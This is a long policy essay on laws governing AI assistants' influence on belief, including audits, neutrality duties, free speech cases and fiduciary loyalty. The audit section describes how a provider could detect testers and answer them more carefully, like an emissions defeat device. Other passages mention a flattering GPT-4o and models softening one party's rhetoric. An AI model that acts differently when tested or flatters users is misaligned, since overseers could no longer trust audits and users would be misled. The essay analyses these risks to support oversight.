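An assistant that deliberately gave one party's supporters the wrong polling date would probably meet all four of the ban's conditions, but one that subtly slanted its answers probably would not. The ban covers distorted behaviour, so a changed opinion that leads to no decision falls outside it. A prosecutor would also struggle to show that leaving out a fact was a manipulative technique, or that voting differently was a significant harm to the voter. The ban applies even when distortion is the effect of a technique and not its aim, provided the technique is manipulative or deceptive.

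The Act separately treats AI systems as high-risk if their makers intend them to influence elections or how people vote, and requires those makers to manage the risks. This rule could cover a campaign's persuasion bot, but it doesn't cover a general assistant unless its provider markets it for that purpose.

Article 53 also requires providers of general-purpose models to produce technical documentation and a public summary of the training content. Dragomir points out that nobody can work out the balance of sources or languages from such a high-level summary. Companies with the most powerful models must also assess systemic risks. The code of practice that accompanies the Act lists four they should always consider: "harmful manipulation", cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. The code covers attempts to distort the beliefs of large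 populations, so it comes closer to addressing epistemic influence than Article 5 does. But it is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it.

### Disclosing system prompts

Companies that follow the code's safety chapter give the Commission's AI Office a report on each of their most powerful models, including its system prompt. The public doesn't see these reports. Dragomir would likewise let regulators collect system prompts in confidence and publish only general findings.

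Disclosing prompts confidentially helps keep attackers from learning about safeguards they could exploit, but a regulator may not read the file for months. Users noticed xAI's unauthorised edits to Grok long before any official could have. Publishing prompts lets far more people check them, although it couldn't have explained why Grok 4 searched for Musk's opinions.

When a provider discloses a prompt, somebody has to check that it is the one in use. The provider could publish a digital fingerprint of each new prompt, a short code computed from the text that changes if anyone alters a single character. A regulator who later obtained the prompt could check it against the fingerprint and confirm when the company adopted it. To confirm that the product used it, an auditor would still have to inspect the company's servers, or run the prompt and compare the results with the answers users received.

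President Trump's July 2025 executive order on "woke AI" makes disclosure a condition of selling language models to federal agencies. Companies can meet it by showing agencies their system prompts or other documents as evidence of any ideological judgments built into the models. The order doesn't require them to disclose anything to the public.

### Frontier-AI bills in the US Congress

Congressional bills on frontier models mostly address dangers other than influence over belief. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would have the Department of Energy test advanced systems for risks such as loss of control, use as weapons and threats to critical infrastructure. It also mentions the erosion of civil liberties. An official might try to stretch that category to include a covert political slant, but the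 bill sets no standard for judging one.

California's 2025 law on frontier models is narrower still. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property in a single incident. An assistant that slanted every answer about an election would fall well outside that definition.

Adding persuasion to the list of dangers would help only a little, because these schemes focus on what a model can do, and all leading models can persuade when told to. A pre-release test would also miss an instruction that an employee adds to the system prompt a month later. A law aimed at influence would have to cover the finished product and keep covering it after launch.

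### Box-ticking

The DSA does both, but its first years give reason for caution. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law studied three rounds of risk assessments, from 2023 to 2025. EDRi's *Five lessons from three years of risk assessments under the Digital Services Act* (2026) presents its conclusion that the assessments, in their present form, are unlikely to provide meaningful transparency or accountability. The newest reports discuss AI at greater length, but not necessarily more openly. X is under investigation over sexual images that Grok may have generated without people's consent. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) finds that X's assessment discusses such images mostly as a risk from AI content made elsewhere.

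An assessment like that can satisfy a checklist because the company chooses how to describe its own risks. OpenAI could write twenty pages about foreign propagandists misusing ChatGPT and one paragraph about its own post-training. To prevent this, the Commission could specify the tests and require companies to report the results in a form that outsiders can compare from year to year.

Elections have been a particular weakness. Quaritsch (2026), in *How Has the DSA Performed in Protecting Election Integrity?*, looked at recent votes in Romania, Germany and Poland and found that outsiders still know too little to judge whether platforms' measures were sufficient. She adds that American companies may have less reason to cooperate now that the Trump administration has threatened trade retaliation over fines. Annual reports are also poorly suited to election campaigns, which may last only six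 weeks.

### Auditors whom the company chooses

Companies select and pay their own DSA auditors, so an auditor that is too critical risks losing a client. X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, gave negative opinions on subjects the Commission was investigating, including systemic risk. X then changed auditors. DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) found that, of the nineteen services that had published two rounds of reports, only X and AliExpress had changed auditors. The change looks bad, though it doesn't prove that X was punishing FTI.

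Auditors still criticise their clients. FTI has rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors two years in a row. Compact magazine reports that 19 of the 21 services with published audits received a negative overall opinion in the second round. KPMG (2026), itself an audit firm, found that negative opinions fell from 11 per cent to 6 per cent. The two results are probably compatible, because KPMG seems to have counted opinions on individual duties, and failing one duty can be enough for a negative overall opinion.

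The greater danger may be that auditors examine the wrong things. An auditor can confirm that OpenAI has a procedure for assessing election risk without testing how ChatGPT answers questions about elections. The Commission could reduce both problems if it had the power to choose the auditors, charge the companies for the audits and set a minimum amount of direct testing.

### Tests that differ from the product

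Even an honest auditor can test a different version of a product from the one people use. The API is convenient for asking thousands of questions, but it may leave out the consumer app's system prompt, memory, search and safeguards. xAI sold businesses a more neutral version of Grok than the one it offered the public, and an auditor who had tested only the business version would have given the public one a good report.

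A company could also deliberately treat auditors differently from ordinary users. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised an emissions test and cut pollution during it. An AI provider could similarly give more careful answers to accounts that send hundreds of political questions in an hour. Spreading the questions across many volunteers' ordinary accounts over several weeks would make this much harder, because the provider's software would have little to distinguish the auditor from other users.

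## Setting duties of neutrality and source diversity

An audit may show that an assistant favours one party or one newspaper, but the provider has to change the assistant only if a law sets a standard for how it should treat competing sources and views. Lawmakers could borrow that standard from telegraph law, which made companies serve everyone alike, or from broadcasting law, which in many countries requires a range of opinions. Both would be hard to apply to a system that writes its own answers. In the United States, the First Amendment's protection of free speech probably rules out the strictest versions of these standards.

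### Common carriage

Common carriage requires a business that carries people, goods or messages for the public to accept every customer on reasonable terms, without unfair discrimination. Courts first applied this duty to ferries and coaches, and in 1910 Congress extended it to American telegraph and telephone companies. The duty suits a telegraph company because it can deliver a message without judging the content, and anyone can check whether it has complied by comparing the words sent with the words delivered.

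An assistant has no message to carry. When the woman in Leeds asks about disability benefits, nobody has given OpenAI a text to deliver to her, so it's unclear what serving everyone alike would mean. There are at least three readings:

- OpenAI must accept every user, whatever her politics. This is easy to apply, but a company can comply by giving everybody the same slanted answer.
- OpenAI must give every user the same answer to the same question. ChatGPT could then no longer explain a tax differently to an accountant and a teenager.
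- OpenAI must treat every source alike. An answer has room for only a few of them, so any sensible way of choosing favours some publishers. A random draw would be fair to publishers and useless to her.

Common carriage works better for the services that an assistant runs on, such as cloud hosting or API access, where a company supplies much the same thing to many customers. A carrier rule could stop a provider from selling API access to one party's campaign while refusing the other's, but it would not regulate what either campaign's chatbot said.

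In 2013, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) closed a long investigation into biased Google search results. It accepted some limited commitments from Google but declined to impose a general duty of neutrality on how results appear, as Srinivasan recounts in a post for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's blog.

### Assistant neutrality

Srinivasan proposes something narrower, which she calls "assistant neutrality". She would leave ranking and page design to the company and regulate who answers first and how the answer shows its sources. The proposal has four parts:

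1. Phone makers could still ship a default assistant, but contracts could not tie the button or wake word to one company, and users could easily reassign it.
2. An assistant would disclose what it relied on, with links to specific sources where feasible.
3. Assistant makers could buy access to search indexes and important datasets on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms.
4. An independent monitor would publish a few figures, including how often answers name their sources.

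She thinks the FTC could act under its existing power over unfair competition, which the commission interpreted broadly in a 2022 policy statement. A later commission could interpret it more narrowly.

The first and third parts overlap with the interoperability and data-sharing orders in competition law. Only the second affects what a reader sees. An assistant that searches the web can comply by listing the pages it retrieved, but a model that answers from training has no such list to disclose. If the law required links anyway, a provider could search for plausible pages after the model had written the answer and link to those, which would misrepresent where the answer came from.

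Calling these duties "neutrality" also overstates what they require. An assistant could name its sources in every answer and score 100 per cent on the monitor's measure while citing the same newspaper each time. Srinivasan's proposal would help with her two aims, keeping the market open and letting users judge an answer for themselves, but it wouldn't correct a slant.

### Whether readers still reach the sources

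Links to sources help readers only if readers follow them. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) found an AI summary in 18 per cent of the Google searches it tracked. People clicked on an ordinary search result in 8 per cent of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 15 per cent of visits to pages without one. They stopped browsing altogether after 26 per cent of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 16 per cent for pages without one.

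This comparison can't show that the summaries caused the difference. Google produced a summary for 60 per cent of searches that began with a question word such as "who" or "why", but for 8 per cent of searches of one or two words. Someone with a quick factual question may not have wanted to visit a website even without a summary.

A randomised experiment has since resolved most of that doubt. In early 2026 Agarwal and Sen recruited more than 1,000 people to install a browser extension that removed Google's AI Overviews for some of them, chosen at random. Over two weeks, when an Overview appeared, it cut clicks on ordinary results by 39.8 per cent. People who saw Overviews didn't find their searches any better or easier. When they clicked through to websites, they stayed no longer than people who didn't see Overviews, although Google has claimed that Overviews send sites higher-quality visits.

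The total loss of website visits depends on how often summaries appear. Suppose the summaries caused the whole gap that Pew found. Out of 1,000 searches, 180 produced a summary, and each of those was 6 percentage points less likely to lead to a website, counting the 1 per cent of visits in which people clicked a link inside the summary. The loss would be about 11 of the 150 visits expected without summaries, or 7 per cent. If every search produced a summary, it would be 40 per cent.

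The evidence that AI answers draw on a narrower range of sources is weaker. Pew found that Wikipedia, YouTube and Reddit together supplied 15 per cent of the sources in AI summaries and 17 per cent of those in ordinary search results. News sites made up 5 per cent of both. Only government sites had a noticeably larger share in summaries, at 6 per cent compared with 2 per cent in ordinary results. But Pew recorded no more than three sources per summary, and its categories don't show whether one newspaper had displaced the rest. In IPPR's British test, as Tobitt reports, an average of 34 per cent of a tool's news citations went to a single brand. Judging whether that is worse than before would require the same figure for ordinary search results. CircleID, an internet policy site, cites a 2025 comparison in which almost all of 27 language models gave less varied answers than a basic web search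 across 155 topics.

According to the Greek news site Infocom, an October 2026 draft report by BEREC, the body of EU telecoms regulators, finds that AI answers may concentrate attention on relatively few sources, and that users can see less of how a service selected and ranked the information. BEREC also points out that AI companies depend on a steady supply of good content, but their answers reduce the visits, advertising and subscriptions that pay for it. It suggests that regulators coordinate existing EU laws, including the Digital Services Act's duty to assess risks to media pluralism.

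### Duties to link to news and display it

Some proposals would go further and require AI companies to show journalism. Şimşek, in *Safeguarding access to reliable information in the age of AI*, lists "visibility or linking obligations for AI interfaces" alongside licences, levies and subsidies. The paper is a starting point for a group of states led by Luxembourg, Ukraine and Spain, and does not represent their official position. Şimşek argues that a society needs reliable news as it needs other infrastructure, so governments shouldn't leave its survival to the market.

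A duty merely to include links would probably achieve little. Agarwal and Sen found that links inside AI Overviews produced only about 8 per cent of all clicks. They suggest making links much more prominent, and note that Overviews reduced visits mainly when placed at the top of the page. A regulator could test different layouts with the kind of browser extension used in their study before making any compulsory.

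A duty of source diversity would be stronger. Suppose a law barred any outlet from supplying more than 30 per cent of an assistant's news citations. On IPPR's figures, Gemini would break the law with the Guardian at 37 per cent, as would AI Overviews with the BBC at 41 per cent and Perplexity with the BBC at 31 per cent. ChatGPT would comply, with the Guardian at 27 per cent. The cap would thus penalise two services for relying on the BBC, which has a legal duty of impartiality, but not ChatGPT, which never cited it. A better rule might require a minimum number of independent newsrooms across many answers on the same subject, but somebody would still have to decide which newsrooms count.

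Displaying a news brand can also harm it. Şimşek notes that Apple suspended its AI summaries of news alerts after the BBC complained about false notifications under its name. Google has reportedly tested AI-written versions of publishers' headlines, and Reporters Without Borders responded by calling for rules that make platforms reproduce news without distorting its meaning. Any duty to display sources would need a similar rule, because otherwise the law could lead platforms to put a newspaper's name on claims it never made.

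### Language models as media technology

Europe has a constitutional basis for such duties in Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects the freedom to receive and impart information. The Convention binds the United Kingdom and every EU member. The European Court of Human Rights has held that states must also take positive steps to secure media pluralism. In *Centro Europa 7 v. Italy* (2012), it found a violation where a company had won a national television licence in 1999 but the state gave it no frequencies for nearly ten years. *Epistemic Subordination* (Abiri and Towfigh, 2026) quotes the court's view that formal access to a channel isn't enough, and that democracy needs "diversity of overall programme content".

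Bouché, Helberger and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLMs as media technology* that these duties should apply to AI too. They define media technology as anything that helps people produce, distribute or consume journalism, and language models now help with all three. The German tabloid BILD, for instance, has a chatbot that answers readers' questions.

Bouché and colleagues contrast this view with the EU AI Act, which treats language models as general-purpose products that carry risks. Under the Act, a model's provider faces heavier duties if training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, or if the Commission decides the model could have a comparable impact. The amount of computing is a poor guide to influence over news, because a model below the threshold might answer most of the questions that people in a small country ask about its politics. Bouché and colleagues also warn, following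 the political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool, that lawmakers tend to fix their idea of a technology while it is still early and clumsy.

Calling language models media technology would give governments a reason to act but would do little for individuals. The Convention binds states, so the woman in Leeds couldn't use it against OpenAI directly. She would have to argue that the United Kingdom had failed to protect pluralism, which took the Italian company years even though it already had a licence. The media label could also help providers. Article 10 protects the press from state interference, and an AI company that counted as part of the media might claim the same protection for its system prompts. Bouché and colleagues write mainly about newsrooms that use language models, and that protection is much easier to justify for newsrooms.

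### Measuring neutrality

Whatever its legal basis, a duty of neutrality needs a test. *Polistemics* covers one part of the problem, which is how a model reports a party's position when the evidence is in front of it. It has three criteria:

- Faithfulness means that the answer represents the evidence accurately, without inventing or omitting anything.
- Impartiality means that the answer doesn't praise or criticise the position, add loaded words or soften the party's own language.
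- Calibration means that the answer is as certain as the evidence allows.

The researchers took official party statements from voting guides for the 2025 German and Dutch elections and asked GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6 Flash about them. They then altered this evidence by removing it, making it vague, adding a contradictory passage, surrounding it with irrelevant passages or replacing it with an opposing party's view. Three smaller AI models judged each answer using yes-or-no questions, and the majority verdict was final.

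For each kind of evidence, the score is the average of the three criteria. The overall score is the geometric mean of those averages, which one low score reduces more than it would an ordinary average. A model that scored 100 on one kind of evidence and 64 on another would have an ordinary average of 82 but a geometric mean of √(100 × 64) = 80.

In the *Polistemics* test on the German election, Claude scored 91.8 per cent, GPT 91.3 and Qwen 86.6. The models averaged 97 per cent with clear evidence and 80 with contradictory evidence, where GPT and Qwen often adopted whichever passage came first. Claude and GPT had similar scores but behaved differently when the evidence was removed. GPT declined to answer every time. Claude usually said that the evidence was missing and then often answered from memory, and 93 per cent of those answers matched the party's true position. *Polistemics* counts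 answering from memory as a fault because the model was given no evidence to support the answer. Voters might well prefer Claude's behaviour, so a regulator who adopted this test would be taking a side on whether models should answer from memory.

Impartiality scores averaged 98 per cent, but the models tended to tone down parties' rhetoric, especially that of the far-right AfD. The AfD's score also improved the most when the researchers replaced party names with labels such as "Party A". This is fairly direct evidence of unequal treatment, since the models were apparently treating similar words differently depending on who had said them. However, the AI judges agreed with one another least on whether rhetoric had been toned down, and no human checked their verdicts. It's also not obvious what the law should require, because a rule against softening would oblige an assistant to pass on inflammatory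 language at full strength.

*Polistemics* can't show whether an assistant finds varied sources for itself, because the researchers supplied the evidence. An assistant that took every fact from the Guardian when searching on its own could still get a perfect score. A regulator would therefore need separate measures for fair reporting, equal treatment of parties and range of sources, because a company could do well on one and badly on another.

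### Harm built in during training

Abiri and Towfigh think all rules about outputs come too late. Models learn mostly from the internet, where English-language and Western material dominates. Training compresses that material into billions of numbers that nobody can trace back to particular sources. Post-training and system prompts then adjust the model's outputs without, in their view, changing the knowledge encoded in it. The majority's way of thinking becomes the default and every other way a deviation from it, which they call "epistemic subordination".

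One example is a religious school that uses an AI-assisted curriculum. The school has always been able to choose its own books, but it can't afford to train its own model, so it takes on the secular Western assumptions in someone else's model. Every answer the model gives might be accurate and polite. Discrimination law covers biased decisions and media law covers editors' choices, so neither would apply here.

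Abiri and Towfigh want the law to govern training itself, including the mix of data, alignment methods and model design. They point to early research that might make this practical, such as a system in which a general model draws on smaller ones, each trained on the knowledge and norms of a particular community.

*Polistemics* offers some support for their diagnosis. When evidence about BSW, a new German party, was contradictory, the models' answers typically merged it into one position and left out the conflict. The researchers suspect the models had learned too little about the party to detect the contradiction, though they inferred this from the pattern of answers rather than measuring it directly.

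However, Abiri and Towfigh probably underestimate how much partisan slant can change after training. A few lines in Grok's system prompt reversed some of its political answers, and grounding can bring in sources that the training data lacked. Their objection is more convincing for minority languages, religions and cultures, where a model may lack the material to answer well under any instructions. Their remedy also has a drawback that they don't discuss at any length, which is that a government able to set the mix of training data would have more control over what people learn from AI than one that could only require links.

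### Whether AI answers are protected speech

American courts have not decided whether the First Amendment covers AI output. Barthold (2026), in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, uses two doctrines to argue that it does. The Supreme Court has recognised a right to receive information, so a law that restricts a chatbot's answers may violate its users' rights even if the chatbot has none. Providers also make expressive choices when they select training data, set alignment goals and design guardrails, and Barthold compares these choices to an editor's.

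Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI have speech rights?* presents the opposing case, that a language model's output isn't speech because the model puts words together according to probabilities and has no intention to communicate. This argument is strongest when nobody chose the model's slant, but it is weak for Grok in July 2025, when people at xAI wrote instructions about which claims it should be willing to make. It also doesn't answer the point about users' rights.

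A Florida lawsuit came close to deciding whether a chatbot's output is speech. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies after her teenage son, who had been talking to one of its chatbots, killed himself. The Star's *In lawsuit over teen's death, US judge rejects arguments* (2025) reports that a federal judge rejected the company's free-speech defence "at least for now". The judge wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech, and FIRE, a free-speech organisation, urged a higher court to review that immediately. The two sides then agreed to settle, which left the issue unresolved, as *How US Courts Are Shaping the Legal Framework for AI* notes.

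The closest Supreme Court case is *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), about laws in Florida and Texas that limited how social networks could remove or demote posts. Texas had called the networks common carriers. The Court sent both cases back because the lower courts hadn't considered everything the laws covered, and it didn't rule on common carriage. But the majority said that a company makes protected editorial choices when it compiles a feed according to its own content standards, and that a state may not interfere with those choices just to produce a better balance of views.

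If judges see a system prompt as that kind of standard, a law requiring balanced political answers would almost certainly fail. But *Moody* leaves room for doubt. The majority did not address feeds that respond only to user behavior, and Justice Amy Coney Barrett wondered in a separate opinion whether First Amendment protection would weaken if a company handed its decisions to an AI system.

Older cases are of limited help to lawmakers. In 1969 the Court upheld the fairness doctrine, which made broadcasters present contrasting views, but it relied on the scarcity of radio frequencies, and assistants face no such physical limit. In 1997 it narrowly upheld the rule that cable companies must carry local television stations. The Court treated Congress's aim of keeping those stations in business as different from balancing opinions. A duty to link to local newspapers might survive on similar reasoning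 if lawmakers could show that AI answers were driving the papers out of business, and Agarwal and Sen's experiment is the kind of evidence they would need. The comparison is imperfect, though, because a cable company controlled the only wire into many homes, and people can easily switch between assistants.

### Rulings since *Moody*

Courts in 2026 have been harder on laws about content than on laws about disclosure or design:

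- In January a federal judge struck down Hawaii's law on election deepfakes because it discriminated by content and speaker, according to Bloomberg Law's *Hawaii Deepfake Election Law is Unconstitutional, Court Says* (2026).
- In March another refused to block a California law that makes AI developers publish summaries of their training data. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the judge's complaint that xAI relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals".
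- In June a California state judge upheld a jury's verdict against Meta and YouTube for harm to a child. Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* explains that she distinguished *Moody* because the harm came from the design of the platforms and not from their content.
- In August Davila (2026), in *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*, refused to stop California from enforcing its rules on personalised feeds against TikTok, Meta and Google.

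Most of these rulings are early, and higher courts may reverse them. If the pattern holds, a rule requiring assistants to name their sources would have a good chance of being upheld in the United States, because it resembles the disclosure law. A rule about reassigning the assistant button looks like a design rule. A duty to balance political answers regulates content and would face the same objection as Hawaii's law.

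Liability could also make assistants less useful. FIRE's *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* argues that an AI developer, unlike a newspaper, can't review every sentence before publication, so a developer who fears lawsuits may block whole subjects. If a law fined OpenAI for each unbalanced answer about benefits, its safest course would be to stop ChatGPT from answering questions about benefits.

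### When a government defines neutrality

FIRE's *California's new chatbot law has a free speech problem* also gives a practical reason for treating answers as speech, warning that officials could otherwise let their own ideology determine what people learn from chatbots. President Trump's July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, is the main test of that worry so far.

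The order requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. Under the first, "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions accurately and acknowledge uncertainty. Under the second, "ideological neutrality", it must not favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. In December 2025, the White House budget office issued purchasing rules that give agencies a way to report answers that break the principles. A vendor that loses a contract for non-compliance may have to pay for its system's removal.

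The order's defenders have some good arguments. The order responds to real failures, including an image generator that changed the race of historical figures. Abiri and Towfigh, whose political concerns are very different, cite the same episode, in which Google's Gemini produced images of racially diverse Nazi soldiers. The government is also acting as a customer, and customers may specify what they buy. An official who uses a model to help decide benefit claims needs one that doesn't distort the facts for a cause. The order also says that the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market, and it allows a company to keep a contested judgment in its product if the company discloses it.

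The order's definition is weak because it names only one side's ideas as dogma, whereas a neutral rule would give the same result if the parties' names were swapped. Its account of DEI also includes concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism, which researchers study and debate. Officials could therefore disagree about whether a model's summary of evidence of racial discrimination in hiring is truth-seeking or dogma.

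Its effects may also reach people who have nothing to do with the American government. A provider could satisfy an agency with a separate system prompt, which would leave other users unaffected. But if it changed the post-training of a model it sells to everyone, the woman in Leeds would get the new answers too. Outsiders would struggle to tell which the provider had done, or why. American law sets some limit on this kind of pressure. In 2013 the Supreme Court ruled that the government could not require AIDS charities to adopt its view of prostitution as a condition of funding, because the condition governed what they said outside the funded programme. An AI company could make a similar argument if an agency objected to the company's answers to other customers.

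Few companies may want to bring that case, since a dispute with the government can harm them. Reason (2026) describes how Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred the Pentagon from using Claude for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. The administration declared the company a supply chain risk, a label it usually reserves for foreign firms, and the president ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. On 26 March a judge blocked those measures with a preliminary injunction. The dispute was about how the Pentagon could use Claude, not about slant, but a provider that has watched it might adjust its model's political answers without being asked.

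Colorado has faced the same accusation as Republican officials, over a 2024 law against discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as hiring. xAI sued in April 2026, and Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk’s xAI Sues Colorado Over AI Anti-Discrimination Law* (2026) quotes its claim that developers would have to "embed the state's preferred views" in their systems. According to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*, the company calls building a model an "expressive act" and relies on *Moody*. If a court agreed, Abiri and Towfigh's plan to regulate training would face a serious constitutional obstacle in the United States. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* reports that the Justice Department took xAI's side, so the federal government was opposing a state's influence over AI models while using its own purchasing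 power to influence them. The two positions are legally compatible, since Colorado was regulating private companies and the federal order covers purchases. HR Dive reports that the court paused enforcement at the parties' joint request, without ruling on xAI's speech claim.

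## Giving users a right to loyalty and protection from manipulation

If a law requires AI systems to be neutral, somebody has to define neutrality, and a government may define it in its own favour. A duty of loyalty reduces this problem, because a court would mainly have to decide whose interests the provider was serving when it shaped an answer. Doctors and lawyers already owe such a duty to the people they advise. If AI providers owed it too, users could sue a provider that hid advertising in its answers or secretly steered them. The duty would do much less to prevent answers that please the user who asked but harm other people.

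### What doctors and lawyers owe

A fiduciary is someone the law requires to act in another person's interest, usually because that person has to rely on them. A patient can't check most of what a surgeon tells her, so the surgeon must not recommend an operation because it pays well. According to Balkin (2014), in *Information Fiduciaries in the Digital Age*, a fiduciary must act with care, avoid conflicts of interest and not profit personally from what the client has entrusted to them. They may also have to tell the client how they are handling it.

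A client can win a claim for breach of loyalty without proving harm. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, gives the example of a trustee who invests trust money in a venture from which she personally profits. She has broken her duty even if the venture succeeds, because nobody could rely on her judgment while she had a stake in the result. The same rule would help users of AI systems, who can rarely prove that a system's slant changed their minds.

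### Balkin's information fiduciaries

Jack Balkin, an American law professor, called doctors, lawyers and accountants "information fiduciaries" because clients trust them with secrets as well as with their money or health. A lawyer who reveals a client's secrets generally can't claim free speech as a defence, although a stranger who revealed the same facts might. Balkin proposed extending the idea to online companies that people have to trust with sensitive information. Such a company could not use the information against its users, even if its terms of service made no promise about it.

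Under his proposal, a company's duties would depend on the service it offers, the trust it invites and the dependence it creates, so Google would not be treated like a psychotherapist. Offering a search function would not by itself make a company a fiduciary. Since legislators might struggle to define these duties and who owes them, he also suggested letting companies volunteer to become fiduciaries in return for tax incentives or legal immunities.

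Balkin's first proposal was about data, but *A Grand Bargain to Make Tech Companies Trustworthy*, which he wrote with Jonathan Zittrain, also covers advice. It warns that a company's advice can be "inconspicuously warped" by its ideology or by its relationships with rich people and governments. The worry about AI answers is very similar.

No court had yet recognised an information fiduciary when scholars debated the idea in a 2019 symposium, according to LPE Project's *Privacy Legislation Not Common Law Duties*, which values the idea mainly as a model for legislation. Radsch (2026) writes in *The Battle for Cognitive Liberty in the Age of Corporate AI* that chatbots and AI agents still have no duty of loyalty.

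### What loyalty would require of an assistant

Lange argues that a provider can become a fiduciary through the way it designs its product. If an assistant presents itself as acting for the user and encourages her to rely on it, the provider has in effect undertaken to act for her, even if its terms deny this. A general-purpose assistant that she has used for months and that stores personal details about her would make its provider a fiduciary, but a tool she used once probably wouldn't.

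For such an assistant, loyalty would mean at least three things:

- **No hidden sponsorship.** Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, imagines a user asking about small-business loans on a platform that payday lenders have funded. The platform would have to tell her about the funding.
- **No steering against the user's stated aims.** If she asks for the cheapest ticket, the provider may not instruct the model to favour a dearer one. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) argues that secret instructions from a company can breach loyalty if they conflict with the user's.
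- **Disclosure of conflicts of interest.** Erickson suggests that Grok, when someone asks it about Elon Musk, could point out who owns it. His test is whether a reasonable person would think the assistant compromised by its ownership, finances or political incentives.

Judging by the earlier experiments on warnings, such a disclosure should name the motive and not merely say that an AI wrote the answer.

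Lange doesn't think disclosing a conflict of interest is enough. A fiduciary should eliminate the conflict if she can, or otherwise neutralise it so that it doesn't affect her judgment. If she can do neither, she should stop the activity. To neutralise a conflict, a provider could separate the staff who work to keep users engaged from those who decide how the model is trained. It could also record why it made each decision and let outsiders review its training.

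Loyalty is harder for an AI company than for a financial adviser, whose commission is separate from her advice. If a company trains its model to keep people talking, the conflict of interest shapes the model's answers. Lange therefore distinguishes between the measures a company might train on. Feedback that tracks whether users benefit creates no conflict. Satisfaction scores are an imperfect substitute, and relying on them is at first a failure of competence. It becomes disloyal if the company knows the scores are misleading but does nothing because fixing the problem would reduce engagement. By this standard, OpenAI's flattering version of GPT-4o began as a mistake, and would have become a breach of loyalty if OpenAI had knowingly kept it to retain users.

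Lange adds a duty of candour, which includes giving users notice before any material change. Under that duty, xAI would probably have had to announce its July 2025 instructions to Grok in advance.

### Loyalty to users and loyalty to shareholders

Khan and Pozen (2019) are the best-known critics of the idea. Their main example in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* was Facebook, whose directors already owe fiduciary duties to its shareholders. In *Symposium*, a summary of their draft, they explain that what is good for Facebook's users will often be bad for those shareholders. Only advertisers pay the company, so it has little reason to put users first. Khan and Pozen also doubt that users have given the informed consent that a fiduciary relationship normally needs, because surveys suggested that over two-thirds didn't know Facebook was classifying their interests and traits.

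Tuch, in *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries*, replies that the critics misread company law. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, directors must pursue profit within the law. If a statute required loyalty to users, directors who deliberately ignored it could be personally liable, even if ignoring it made money. Financial firms with shareholders already owe duties to their clients, and Tuch finds no sign that courts have seen a conflict. He adds that a strong temptation to exploit people is a reason to impose a fiduciary duty.

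Tuch has the stronger argument about company law, since a duty to users would bind a company in the same way as a pollution limit. But he accepts that the effect on companies' business models depends on how demanding the duty is. *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2022) sets out this choice for lawmakers: the strictest duties would protect people most but could make it quite costly for companies to collect and use data. A vague duty would let companies conclude that their users' interests matched their own. A privacy scholar argues on TeachPrivacy that Khan and Pozen took the proposal too literally, and that lawmakers can borrow ideas from fiduciary law without copying all of it. That answers some of their objections, but lawmakers would still have to specify which parts to borrow.

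The two sides also disagree about free speech. Balkin hoped that American courts would accept limits on a fiduciary's speech that they would reject for a stranger's, but Khan and Pozen call this benefit "probably chimerical". For AI, a rule against concealing payments looks fairly safe from a free speech challenge, because it resembles other disclosure rules. A court might be less willing to let a jury decide whether an AI's answer to a political question was loyal to the user.

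Khan and Pozen's other objection is harder to answer. They want reformers to consider whether a company like Facebook "ought to enjoy that kind of power in the first place", according to Open Markets Institute's *“Information Fiduciaries” Idea Won’t Fix Platform Monopolies*. If one assistant had 80 per cent of users and was perfectly loyal to each of them, its provider would still choose the sources that most of the public saw. Balkin had said from the start that size and antitrust were separate questions, and Lange presents his duties as an addition to competition policy. A country could therefore have both kinds of law, but legislators might still pass the easier one and stop. It is a little worrying that Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Facebook, appeared to endorse the fiduciary idea in an interview.

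### Advertising inside ChatGPT

OpenAI started showing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. Less than two years earlier, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had called the combination of ads and AI "uniquely unsettling" and a "last resort" (Built In's *Ads Are Coming to ChatGPT. What Does That Mean for Users?*). Ads reached Britain on 11 August and 31 other European countries from 24 August, bringing the total to 40 markets (Antena 3's *Ultimele zile fără reclame pe ChatGPT*). Euronews' *ChatGPT to start showing ads across Europe next week* (2026) reported that it was still unclear how regulators would treat them.

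OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) sets out the rules for showing ads to adults on the free plan and the cheapest paid plan. OpenAI labels the ads and separates them from the answer. It chooses them based on the topic of the conversation and the user's past chats and reactions to ads. Advertisers get only totals, such as the number of clicks. OpenAI says that ads don't influence answers and that none may appear near subjects such as health or politics. Free users can turn ads off if they accept fewer messages a day.

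As described, this arrangement satisfies much of a duty of loyalty, because the sponsorship is visible and doesn't affect the advice. Outsiders can only partly check that the advice is unaffected. They could put the same questions to accounts with and without ads and compare the answers, but they would miss any commercial slant that post-training had introduced into the answers for both groups.

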